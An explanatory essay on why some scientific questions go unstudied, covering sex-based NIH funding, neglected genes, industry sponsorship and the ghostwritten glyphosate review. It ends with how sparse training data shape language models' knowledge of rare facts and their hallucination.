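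Deaths are a poor measure of illnesses that disable people for decades without killing them. In a 2021 article Arthur Mirin instead compared funding by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with disability-adjusted life years. These add the years people lose to early death to the years they live with illness, weighted by severity. Funding "favours" men when a disease mainly affects men and gets more money than its burden would predict, or mainly affects women and gets less. Funding favoured men for nearly three-quarters of the diseases that mainly affect one sex, according to #MEAction's *Does the US spend more Money Researching diseases affecting men?* (2020). The imbalance was about twice as large for these diseases as for those whose funding favoured women, according to an article in The Hill. Mirin has a stake in this as chair of the California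 chapter of #MEAction, a patient group for ME/CFS, a chronic illness that mostly affects women.

Nuzzo's *NIH Funding of Men's and Women's Health Research, 1988-2022* reaches the opposite result by adding up the money that the NIH labels as men's or women's health research. It finds that the NIH spent more than twice as much on women's. Nuzzo's and Mirin's findings can both be true, because Nuzzo's totals ignore the burden of disease and Mirin's method ignores most research on conditions that affect both sexes. The National Academies' *A New Vision for Women's Health Research* (2025) points out that, for those conditions, one would also have to know whether the studies looked for differences between women and men.

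### Do scientists skip what is implausible?

Scientists have limited time and try to spend it on ideas that look likely to work. A claim that has gone untested for decades may therefore be one that experts considered and quietly dismissed. If that is usually what happens, it is reasonable for a reader or a language model to give neglected claims a low probability.

The gene data partly support this. Suppose that 40% of the most studied genes (an invented figure) show a particular sign of importance. If that sign is three to five times as common among them as among the least studied genes, then 8% to 13% of the least studied genes show it. Neglect would be a good reason to lower the estimated chance that a gene shows the sign from 40% to about 10%, but not to 1%.

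Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) tested the objection more directly in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* by looking for the stage at which little-studied genes disappear. They collected experiments that examine thousands of genes at once, listed the "hits" (genes with a statistically significant result), and checked which ones the scientists had named in the title or abstract. Fifteen studies that disabled genes with the editing tool CRISPR had 9,268 hits, but their titles and abstracts named only 18. In 148 studies of gene activity, 161 of 18,295 hits were named. As a group, the hits had received about as much earlier research as genes in general, while the named ones had received far more. The experiments had identified little-studied genes, but the scientists left them out when they wrote up the results.

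The larger of these figures is less impressive than it looks. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so almost every gene was a hit in at least one of the 148 studies, and being a hit meant little. The CRISPR result is stronger because about half of all genes were not hits. Genome-wide association studies fit the objection better, because their typical hit was already better studied than 75% of genes. In that kind of research, new evidence does tend to concern genes that have already received attention.

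Factors other than plausibility also guide which genes researchers name. Of the yes-or-no factors that Richardson and colleagues tested, the availability of a plasmid (a ready-made loop of DNA for experiments) in a widely used catalogue best predicted which genes were named. This availability could be a cause of attention or a result of it. Fear for one's career is also a common explanation for the neglect of little-studied genes, but papers on them have on average drawn more citations than other gene papers since 2001. For papers reporting large-scale experiments, there was no clear gain or loss in citations, so researchers had little reason to change their habits.

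The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and often turned up in studies of gene activity. According to Stoeger and colleagues, nobody followed this up until shortly before 2018, when experiments showed that the gene helps stabilize the junctions between the cells that line organs. This example was chosen because the follow-up found something, and there must be other neglected genes for which it would find nothing.

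Gun research is the clearest case against the objection. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, from using its injury-prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control". The law did not ban research, but it left officials and scientists unsure what they could study, and funding fell. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues say that evidence linking gun ownership to harm prompted the law. Research became scarce after studies had found a link, so the scarcity cannot be a sign that scientists thought there was nothing to find. It is not evidence of harm either, because the same uncertainty could deter a study that would have found a gun policy useless.

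Some of the money has returned. Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again for the first time* (2020) reported a budget of $25 million, split between the CDC and the NIH. Congress provided the same amount for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the AAMC, the association of US medical schools. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to remove all of it, according to *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026), a statement by Giffords, a group that campaigns against gun violence. Because the amount of gun research changes with the federal budget, it is not a reliable measure of the subject's scientific promise.

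Among the cases of undone science, the objection is strongest for the environmental causes of breast cancer, because many cancer researchers do seem to have thought other lines of work more promising. The agreement of the charity's supporters adds little to that, since they were deferring to the scientists rather than judging the evidence. By contrast, researchers didn't test moderate drinking as a treatment because they were under pressure, not because they thought it wouldn't work. And nobody could have judged the plausibility of harm from each of tens of thousands of chlorinated compounds, so for most of them the lack of studies reflects only the size of the task.

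Mirin's comparison cannot settle the question because it measures funding for diseases, not the treatment of particular claims. Some illnesses may get little money because scientists have no promising leads. But a lack of money can also cause a lack of leads, and it is hard to see why leads would be so much scarcer for women's diseases than for men's.

### AI and the choice of topics

Scientists who use AI now have a further reason to choose some questions over others. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Another model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers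 then drew random batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers.

Hao and colleagues describe this as a 4.63% contraction in the volume of topics studied. The figure compares how widely AI papers and other papers are spread, so it doesn't mean that about one topic in twenty has vanished. It also doesn't compare science before AI with science after it. Since fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, the effect on science as a whole must so far have been much smaller. Papers that share a method may also share vocabulary, which could place them closer together even when their subjects differ.

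AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data and had almost no relation to funding priority. A neglected topic usually has little data, so it would tend to attract less AI-assisted work even if funders were keen on it. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, which gives researchers another reason to favor topics with plentiful data. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and most of their data predate large language models.

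*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of what might happen with those models. In its mathematical model, a researcher spends a fixed time on a new project before learning its scientific value, v. The researcher can then drop it or spend a further time t developing it, for a benefit of v × u(t), where u(t) is the share of the project's value that the work captures. This share stays at zero until the paper reaches a publishable minimum, then climbs towards 1 with diminishing returns. Time spent on one project is time lost to others, so each unit of time forgoes λ, the average benefit per unit of time that the researcher can gain over many projects. A project is worth developing only if v × u(t) exceeds λt for some t.

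The effect of language models depends on which stage of research they speed up. If they shorten the early stage, starting a new project takes less time, so λ rises and researchers drop a larger share of their projects. If they reduce the minimum work needed to write up a project, researchers publish some that they would once have dropped. Abandoned projects could therefore account for more of the gaps in the literature in fields where AI mainly helps with discovery, and fewer in fields where it mainly helps with writing. A project's value in this model also differs from the chance that its hypothesis is true, since a true result can be too dull to publish.

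AI could also affect which topics researchers study if it is used to judge their work. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two openly available models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. The models used the four-point quality scale of Britain's national research assessment. Both tended to give higher scores to articles about genes, cells and viruses, and lower scores to articles that mentioned hospitals or questionnaires. Without expert scores for the same articles, Thelwall could not tell whether this was bias or a real difference in quality.

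The models' scores also differed systematically by topic. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to research on viruses and genomes, and Gemma 3 27B to research on machine learning and randomised trials. Thelwall defines bias as a systematic departure from the correct score, such as the average that a large group of experts would give. The two models' scores cannot both match that average, so at least one model is biased, but the comparison cannot show which. Even if the scores had agreed, both models could have been biased, because they could have learned the same preference from similar training text.

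The models scored published articles, so their effect on what scientists study would depend on how institutions used the scores. Thelwall mentions that experts short of time already rely on shortcuts such as journal rankings when they make hiring, promotion and funding decisions based on an applicant's record. If a university used either model for these decisions, a researcher who surveys hospital patients would start at a disadvantage to one who sequences viruses, even if the work was just as good.

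## How industry funding shapes what is on record

Companies often pay for research on their own products, and this can distort the record in two ways. The first is the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that favour the sponsor. For example, a soft drink company might pay for a trial of its drink, and the report might play down weight gain. The second is agenda bias, which affects which studies are done. If the company pays for ten careful trials of exercise and none of soft drinks, every result may be correct, but the trials will add nothing to what readers know about the drinks.

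### Sponsored results

The best evidence of a funding effect comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

| How often sponsored studies favoured the product | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
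|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether it works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies find that a product works, 63 or 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The interval for harms runs from well below 1 to well above it, so we cannot tell from these papers whether sponsorship makes products look safer.

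Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on most standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Careless methods therefore do not explain the gap. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often (a risk ratio of 0.83).

The choice of comparison may explain part of the funding effect. Akl and Khamis (2019), in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, cite an overview of clinical trials from 2006, in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can produce a correct result, but doctors can't learn from it whether a competitor's drug works better. In these cases the sponsor's choice of question helps produce the favourable result,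 so agenda bias and the funding effect overlap.

A reader cannot tell from the average gap how far to discount any one sponsored result. Suppose that half of all drugs tested work, and that independent trials report a benefit for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. About 43% of independent trials will then be favourable, and a drug with a favourable trial has a 94% chance of working. A risk ratio of 1.27 would make 54% of sponsored trials favourable. If all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, a drug with a favourable sponsored trial has only a 74% chance of working. If they instead come from companies choosing more promising drugs to test, the chance is 97%, slightly higher than for an independent trial. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks miss an industry bias, which counts against the second explanation, but their figures are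 not enough to work out how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

The gap can be much larger for food. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, classified the conclusions of 500 papers on meat and health. Conclusions were favourable to meat in 75% of the papers with meat industry funding and 10% of the independently funded ones. Studies with any tie to the industry had 16.4 times the odds of a favourable conclusion. Odds exaggerate differences in likelihood, so the paper's description of these studies as "16 times more likely" to reach one is too strong. The two percentages differ by a factor of about 7.5.

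Agenda bias could also explain some of this gap. Teimouri and colleagues counted a conclusion as favourable if it reported increased nutritional value and included no negative statement. A sponsor that pays for an accurate study of the iron in beef therefore adds a favourable paper to the record without distorting any result.

Other comparisons find little or no effect. Akl and Khamis cite a systematic review of nutrition studies that put the risk ratio for favourable conclusions at 1.31, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.72, which includes 1 (no difference). *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings, mostly because of research on grains.

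*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports the reverse of the usual pattern. In early experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs, the average effect was more than twice as large when there was no industry funding. Only three of the studies were funded by industry alone, though 12 with mixed funding gave similar results. One possible reason is that a company wants accurate results from early experiments before it spends heavily on trials in people.

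### Sponsored questions

A review led by Alice Fabbri gathered 36 articles on how companies influence research agendas. In 19 of them, according to the University of Sydney (2018), industry tended to favour research on products, processes or activities that companies can sell. Seven others drew on internal company documents, and ten on surveys or interviews with researchers. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who write systematic reviews, points out that drug companies, for example, pay for research on treatments rather than on prevention, which would compete with their market.

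Fabbri and two colleagues also examined papers from projects funded by food companies. About 40% were about physical activity and about 10% were about highly processed foods. Akl and Khamis present this contrast as evidence of a biased agenda. Fabbri's team had searched the websites of ten large companies, but only Coca-Cola and Mars listed their projects in enough detail to trace. Those projects led to 204 papers. Of the 24 papers from Mars, which makes chocolate, 23 were about nutrients and one was about physical activity, so the emphasis on exercise came almost entirely from Coca-Cola. The study had no comparison group of independent papers, so it cannot show that 40% is unusually high.

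In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero compared the topics of 121 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, on nutrition and obesity by source of funding. A companion analysis did the same for trials. Neither found a statistically significant difference, but few of the papers declared food company funding, so both analyses could easily have missed a real difference. Altman and Bland found the same weakness in small "negative" trials.

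Testoni and colleagues object to the methods of several studies that concluded commercial links do not significantly skew academic agendas. Those studies relied on interviews, surveys or case studies, but a scientist may not notice outside influence, and a university with no company funding can pick up a company's priorities from a university that has some. They looked instead at who writes papers with whom in leading health journals, and found Roche, Merck, Novartis, AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline among the 200 most prominent institutions between 1999 and 2008. This shows that drug companies are well placed to influence academic research, but we cannot tell from co-authorship alone who chose the topic.

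The evidence on alcohol is also limited. McCambridge and Mialon (2018), in *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, reviewed 161 publications and found widespread concern among researchers, some dissent, and few studies that tested whether the concerns were justified. They mention a $100 million trial of whether alcohol benefits the heart, with about two-thirds of the money reportedly provided by five producers. Such a trial could answer that question reliably and still be too short to detect slower harms such as cancer.

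Companies can also influence what gets studied by controlling what researchers need for their work. Clinical trials of cannabis in Canada cannot use products from ordinary shops, so researchers depend on companies to supply the drug. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (Grundy, Imahori and colleagues, 2023) found 72 papers about cannabis with ties to Canadian cannabis companies, only ten of which concerned safety or harms. Social media companies have even more control because only they hold the data on what users see. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) describes a partnership between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook, to study the 2020 US election. Some of its studies found that changing the algorithm had little effect on political attitudes. It later emerged that Facebook had made significant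 changes to its algorithm during the study period, and few outsiders could get the data to check what difference that made.

Sponsors also pay for research that might not otherwise happen. In Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows*, a defender of industry funding argues that nutrition research needs it because US government support has been flat for decades. If Coca-Cola had funded nothing, there would be fewer studies of exercise, and the gap in research on soft drinks would be just as large, though perhaps easier to see.

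### The Science for Profit model

*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) describes how companies influence science and its use in policy. It draws on 68 publications about eight industries, including tobacco, fossil fuels, gambling and pharmaceuticals, and sorts the findings into five broad strategies made up of 64 specific ones.

Companies influence which research exists by funding "safe" studies that draw attention away from the harm their products do. They may also study a risk in secret so that they can hide the results, or try to block funding for independent research. Once unfavourable research is public, they try to change how people interpret it by promoting standards of proof it cannot meet, obtaining and re-analysing the raw data, or attacking the scientists. To spread favourable research, they pay experts and set up front groups that repeat the same message,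 which makes a few sources look like a consensus.

Companies lobby governments for rules that require very strong evidence before a regulator can act, and for impact assessments that rely on industry data. They also try to look trustworthy by maintaining visible links with universities and by hiding their role in research where it would raise suspicion.

Legg and colleagues searched for publications about corporate influence and then looked for more to fill gaps in their scheme. Their list therefore shows the range of what companies have done, but not how often they have done it. Five of the publications had authors with ties to the industries they wrote about, and these five described much the same strategies as the rest.

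The sugar industry's dental research is a documented case of "safe" research. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* (Fabbri, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2025) cites internal documents from 1959 to 1971 which reveal that the industry funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up dental plaque, and so drew attention away from measures to reduce sugar consumption. Both were reasonable things to study, and either could have saved many teeth. Neither required people to eat less sugar, which suited the industry. The resulting papers could have been entirely accurate, and without the internal documents, a reader could not have distinguished the industry's motive from a scientist's ordinary interest in vaccines.

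When a company avoids research because it suspects the answer, the absence of a study can even be evidence of harm, as in the earlier calculation. The sugar documents do not quite fit that example, because they concern where the industry steered attention rather than a test it declined to run.

### How honest studies can mislead

Suppose inactivity and soft drinks are equally important causes of obesity, and any competent study of either detects the effect 60% of the time. A soft drink company pays for most of the research, so there are eight studies of inactivity and two of soft drinks. All ten teams work honestly and publish whatever they find. On average, 4.8 of the inactivity studies and 1.2 of the soft drink studies will be positive. A reader who counts positive findings will see four for inactivity to every one for soft drinks, which is the same as the ratio of studies funded.

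Dividing the positive findings by the number of studies corrects the error, since the rate is 60% for both causes. But this only works if the negative studies are on record. If journals publish only the positive ones, the reader again sees four positive findings for one cause to every one for the other, and doesn't know how many studies to divide by.

Even a careful reader will be less sure about soft drinks than about inactivity. Suppose the reader starts at 50% for each cause and 5% of studies find an effect where there is none. Five positive studies out of eight raise the probability for inactivity above 99.9%, while one positive out of two raises the probability for soft drinks to 83%. There is also a 16% chance that both soft drink studies miss the effect, which would lower the probability to 15%. These figures are correct given the evidence, but weaker evidence about soft drinks does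 not mean that they matter less.

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described a related process, industrial selection, in a 2017 paper. Scientists differ in the methods they prefer, and some methods happen to favour a company's product. The company can influence research without bribing anyone, by funding the scientists whose methods already suit it. Those scientists then publish more, and a system that rewards productivity gives them more posts and influence. Holman and Bruner use drugs for irregular heartbeats as a historical case. Some researchers judged these drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, which many of them did. A large trial that counted deaths later found that some of the drugs killed patients.

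In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten laboratories use a method that favours the product and ten use one that does not, and each publishes two papers a year. A sponsor then funds the first ten, which allows each of them to publish six. They now produce 60 of the 80 papers, or 75%. If universities hire in proportion to publications, 15 of the next 20 laboratories will use the favourable method. With the same funding, those 15 will produce 90% of the papers, although no scientist has changed their mind or misreported a result. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. In this example, a public funder that rewarded long publication lists would send most of its money to the same laboratories.

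In the obesity example, the methods were equally good and only the number of studies differed, so a reader could correct for agenda bias by counting the studies. Industrial selection, however, leaves many studies that share the same flaw, so counting them makes the error worse.

### The ghost-written glyphosate review

Glyphosate is a weed killer that Monsanto developed and sold as Roundup. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by outside scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". A lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public in 2017. In one, an employee proposed saving money on another paper "by us doing the writing" and having outside scientists "edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review that way. *Glyphosate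 safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (Retraction Watch, 2025) describes the case.

The review became widely cited, as Monsanto had wanted. Writing in Undark (2025), Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes quote an employee's hope that it would become "'the' reference" on glyphosate's safety. In a study of its influence, published in *Environmental Science & Policy* in 2025, they found that it was among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. Other researchers and Wikipedia articles continued to cite it without criticism after the emails became public. Most of the policy documents that cited it also did so uncritically, according to *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, an account of their findings by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

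A reader who saw the claim in a journal, a government report and an encyclopedia might have thought three independent sources agreed, when all three could have relied on the same review. In the obesity example, each positive finding at least came from a separate study.

In July 2025, Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review, and it did so late that year. Its co-editor, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that he had not received a complaint before. In its notice, the journal objected to the hidden authorship and to the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies for its conclusion about cancer, although other studies existed. The journal also raised the possibility that the authors had received undisclosed payments from Monsanto, as Nestle (2025) reports. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's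 role.

In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) call for the journal to reverse the retraction. Their group of 66 researchers argues that nobody has shown a scientific weakness that would justify retracting the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Van den Berg has refused to reverse the decision.

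The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to be. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) examines three documents that a US health institute published in November 2026 and finds no new data in them and little support for a link. A ghost-written review can reach the right conclusion, but it should not count as an independent judgment.

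Other cases may exist. The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating two more glyphosate papers, from 2013 and 2015, whose authors deny that Monsanto wrote them. According to a government memo described in SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency has known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghost-wrote an influential 2013 paper, apparently the one under investigation, but kept relying on it. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis told AFP, in a story carried by TerraDaily, that he was sure there were many such papers but that they were very hard to find without litigation. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the total.

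### What a language model can learn about sponsors

A language model could trust a sponsored result too much or fail to notice a question that no sponsor wanted to ask.

Trust is the easier of the two to test. Researchers could show a model the same summary of a drug trial several times, changing only the stated funder, and ask for the probability that the drug works. The answer should depend on the funder, since who paid is relevant information. But the model should not discount sponsored trials entirely, because a favourable one left a 74% chance that the drug works even under the pessimistic assumption in the earlier example.

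The model can make this adjustment only if it has information about who funded the research, and papers often leave that out. Of the 204 papers from projects funded by Coca-Cola and Mars, 31% disclosed neither company funding nor a conflict of interest. Teimouri and colleagues could not determine whether 99 of their 500 papers had ties to the meat industry. The glyphosate review credited Monsanto's scientists with helping, although they wrote it. Even when a paper discloses its sponsor, a news story or encyclopedia article may repeat the conclusion without mentioning the sponsor.

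To test whether a model can detect missing research, researchers could give it the ten obesity studies and ask which cause matters more. A good answer would include the facts that both causes have the same rate of positive findings and that soft drinks have had a quarter as many studies. An answer of "inactivity, because more studies support it" would present the sponsor's choice of topic as a finding. This test is harder than the one about trust because a study that nobody ran has no disclosure statement. The model would need enough background information about obesity to predict that there should be research on soft drinks, and then detect how little there was.

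## How uneven training data become uneven knowledge

People of European ancestry make up over 78% of the participants in genome-wide association studies but only 16% of the world's population, as Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI*. Their automated search of 4,514 abstracts from large-scale studies of genes, proteins and other molecules found that only 2.7% mentioned the participants' ancestry or ethnicity. A model trained on this literature therefore learns from far more results about people of European ancestry than about anyone else, often without any indication of whom a result describes.

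Long-tail knowledge consists of facts that appear rarely in a model's training data. Research funding is only one influence on how often a fact appears. A footballer's birthplace can be on thousands of pages although nobody funded a study of it, while the result of a careful trial in a minor journal may be on only a handful. But a topic that few people study rarely has many pages reporting results, so facts about it tend to be in the long tail.

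### What repetition does

When a model is pretrained on the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", a small adjustment to its parameters makes "Florence" more probable after "Dante was born in". One adjustment is rarely enough for the model to learn the fact, and the adjustments for millions of other pages can undo it. If the fact appears on 10,000 pages, the model gets about 10,000 adjustments in the same direction, and because the pages word the fact differently, the model can later answer questions phrased in ways that weren't in its training data.

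The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes other ways models lose rare facts. Learning a common pattern often lowers a model's average prediction error more than memorising an exception does, so a model may learn that people born in 18th-century France were peasants and fail to learn about an individual who was not. A model also has to store more features than it has dimensions, so features overlap, and the overlap degrades rare ones most. Post-training that penalises wrong answers can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions or decline to answer them.

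A model can also learn a fact in training but fail to produce it. Many systems discard the least probable text fragments before choosing the next one. If a system keeps only the most probable fragments that together make up 90% of the probability, a correct but rare name with a probability of 3% may never appear. A model may recall a weakly stored fact only when the question closely resembles the original text. Failing to answer one question therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

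### Rare facts in early models

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of repetition by counting the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough because only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained relevant information.

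Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the background text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents had caused the model's earlier success.

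Collecting more text of the same kind would not have helped much. Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by how many relevant documents each of five text collections held. The rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97, so models from different developers are likely to have many of the same gaps. Larger models did better on rare facts, but when they extended the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on them, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM had.

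*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of each question's subject. On the 4,000 least popular of about 14,000 questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 19%. These models are now old, and their scores are only of historical interest. Looking things up helped more than size did, since a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on the same questions when a search system gave it a Wikipedia passage.

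Some of the right answers were only good guesses. When asked for the colour of something obscure, models often answered "red", the most common answer to such questions. Guessing "red" is sensible when only the top answer counts, and it does not show that the models underweighted the other colours.

Both studies used questions about facts that somebody had written down. No page reports a result for an untested claim, so neither a larger model nor a search system can supply one, although a search may show that no study exists. Long-tail knowledge still matters indirectly, because a model has little information for estimating a base rate if facts about similar chemicals are also rare.

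### Famous neighbours and misplaced confidence

Models are especially likely to get a rare fact wrong when a similar but more common fact competes with it. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" influenced its answer more than "singer" did. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training models from scratch on artificial sentences in which one fact appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the competing fact.

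Their measure, R, divides two rates. One is how often the model gives the common answer to a question about the rare fact, which is an error. The other is how often it gives the common answer to a question about the common fact, which is correct. If the rates are 45% and 90%, R is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that

R = α × log(P / P₀)

where P is how many times as often the common fact appears, and α and P₀ are constants that they fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, equal multiples add equal amounts. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises R by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

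R also rose with model size, which seems to conflict with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that larger models did better on rare facts. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues paired every rare fact with a nearly identical common one, while many rare facts in ordinary text have no such competitor.

Badhe and colleagues report a broader form of the law, in which models make more errors on less popular facts but their confidence does not fall in proportion. For example, accuracy might drop from 90% to 30% while confidence drops only from 90% to 80% (invented figures). Zhang and colleagues' formula, which concerns popularity relative to a rival, covers only the errors, so the claim about confidence needs separate evidence. If that claim is right, readers cannot use a model's confident tone to tell a well-documented answer from a poorly documented one.

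Overshadowing could raise or lower a model's confidence in a neglected claim. Far more people have written about chloramine, the disinfectant, than about its breakdown product chloronitramide. If chloramine overshadowed chloronitramide, a model would answer questions about chloronitramide with what it had learned about chloramine. It would tend to understate the harm if its sources mostly described chloramine as safe in tap water, and to overstate it if they mostly described chloramine poisonings.

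### Facts that appear once

Researchers can use a set of training data to estimate how much is missing from it. Suppose someone draws 1,000 facts at random from a very large body of text, with repeats allowed, and 200 of them turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next draw will be a new fact at 200 / 1,000, or 20%.

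If we pick one of the 1,000 draws at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact is not among the other 999, because this is true of 200 of the draws. A draw made after 999 others therefore has about a 20% chance of producing a new fact, and the chance is almost the same after 1,000.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply this to language models. Their example of a fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, which is arbitrary, like a birthday. If 20% of the facts in fresh text are new, a model that imitates the text faithfully must also produce new statements about 20% of the time. But the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and there are vastly more plausible lunches than real ones, so nearly all of its new statements will be false.

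Under their assumptions, the following holds with at least 99% probability, where n is the number of training documents:

rate of invention ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

Suppose there are a million documents, 20% of the facts appear only once, miscalibration is 2 percentage points, and there are ten million possible falsehoods for every fact. The third term is then negligible and the last term is 0.7 points, so at least 17.3% of what the model generates must be invented. With only 1,000 documents, the last term would be 22 points and the lower bound would be negative, so the formula would not rule out a model that invents nothing.

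Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, describe the result for a perfectly calibrated model as an approximate equality between its rate of invention and the share of facts that training missed. In practice the match is loose. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests the relationship and finds that the coefficients vary a great deal with the model's type and size and with the data.

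In this theorem, "calibrated" means that the model generates statements about as often as they occur in ordinary text, not that its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that answered "I don't know what she ate for lunch" would break Kalai and Vempala's condition, because text about lunches seldom continues that way, but it would not be overconfident. They stress that made-up statements are not inevitable, since post-training can reduce them, though doing so makes the model less calibrated in this sense.

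*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* describes one way to make that trade, by deliberately shifting probability towards facts that the model has learned well. The model then invents less, but the shift takes probability away from unseen statements, some of which are true. A model that repeats only well-learned facts would rarely propose a true claim that nobody has tested.

### Discoveries from the same source

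The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for statements about what people ate for lunch, but applied to science, the assumption would itself underweight unstudied harms. It would treat the claim that chloronitramide is harmful as no more likely than any other unseen statement, almost all of which are false, even if similar chemicals suggested a probability of 20%.

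*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that discovery is practically impossible under that assumption. It instead treats some unseen statements as a frontier of claims that existing knowledge makes plausible but does not settle. If the frontier claims that a model proposes have an average probability γ of being true, the model makes γ / (1 − γ) discoveries for every false proposal on the frontier. That is one discovery per false proposal when γ is 50%, and one for every four when γ is 20%.

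Researchers tested whether facts seen only once in training help a model make discoveries. In one task, two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, had to propose a material's exact chemical formula from its elements, its desired properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy. The researchers kept the number of training examples the same but varied the share whose combination of elements occurred only once, from none to all.

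The more combinations appeared only once in the training data, the more new materials the model found. The same was true in a second task, choosing a single change to a DNA sequence to give it a specified activity. The pattern held for both models, with either one attempt or 16. A control experiment fixed the number of different combinations at 5,000 among 10,000 examples, and discoveries still increased with the number that appeared only once, so variety alone does not explain the result.

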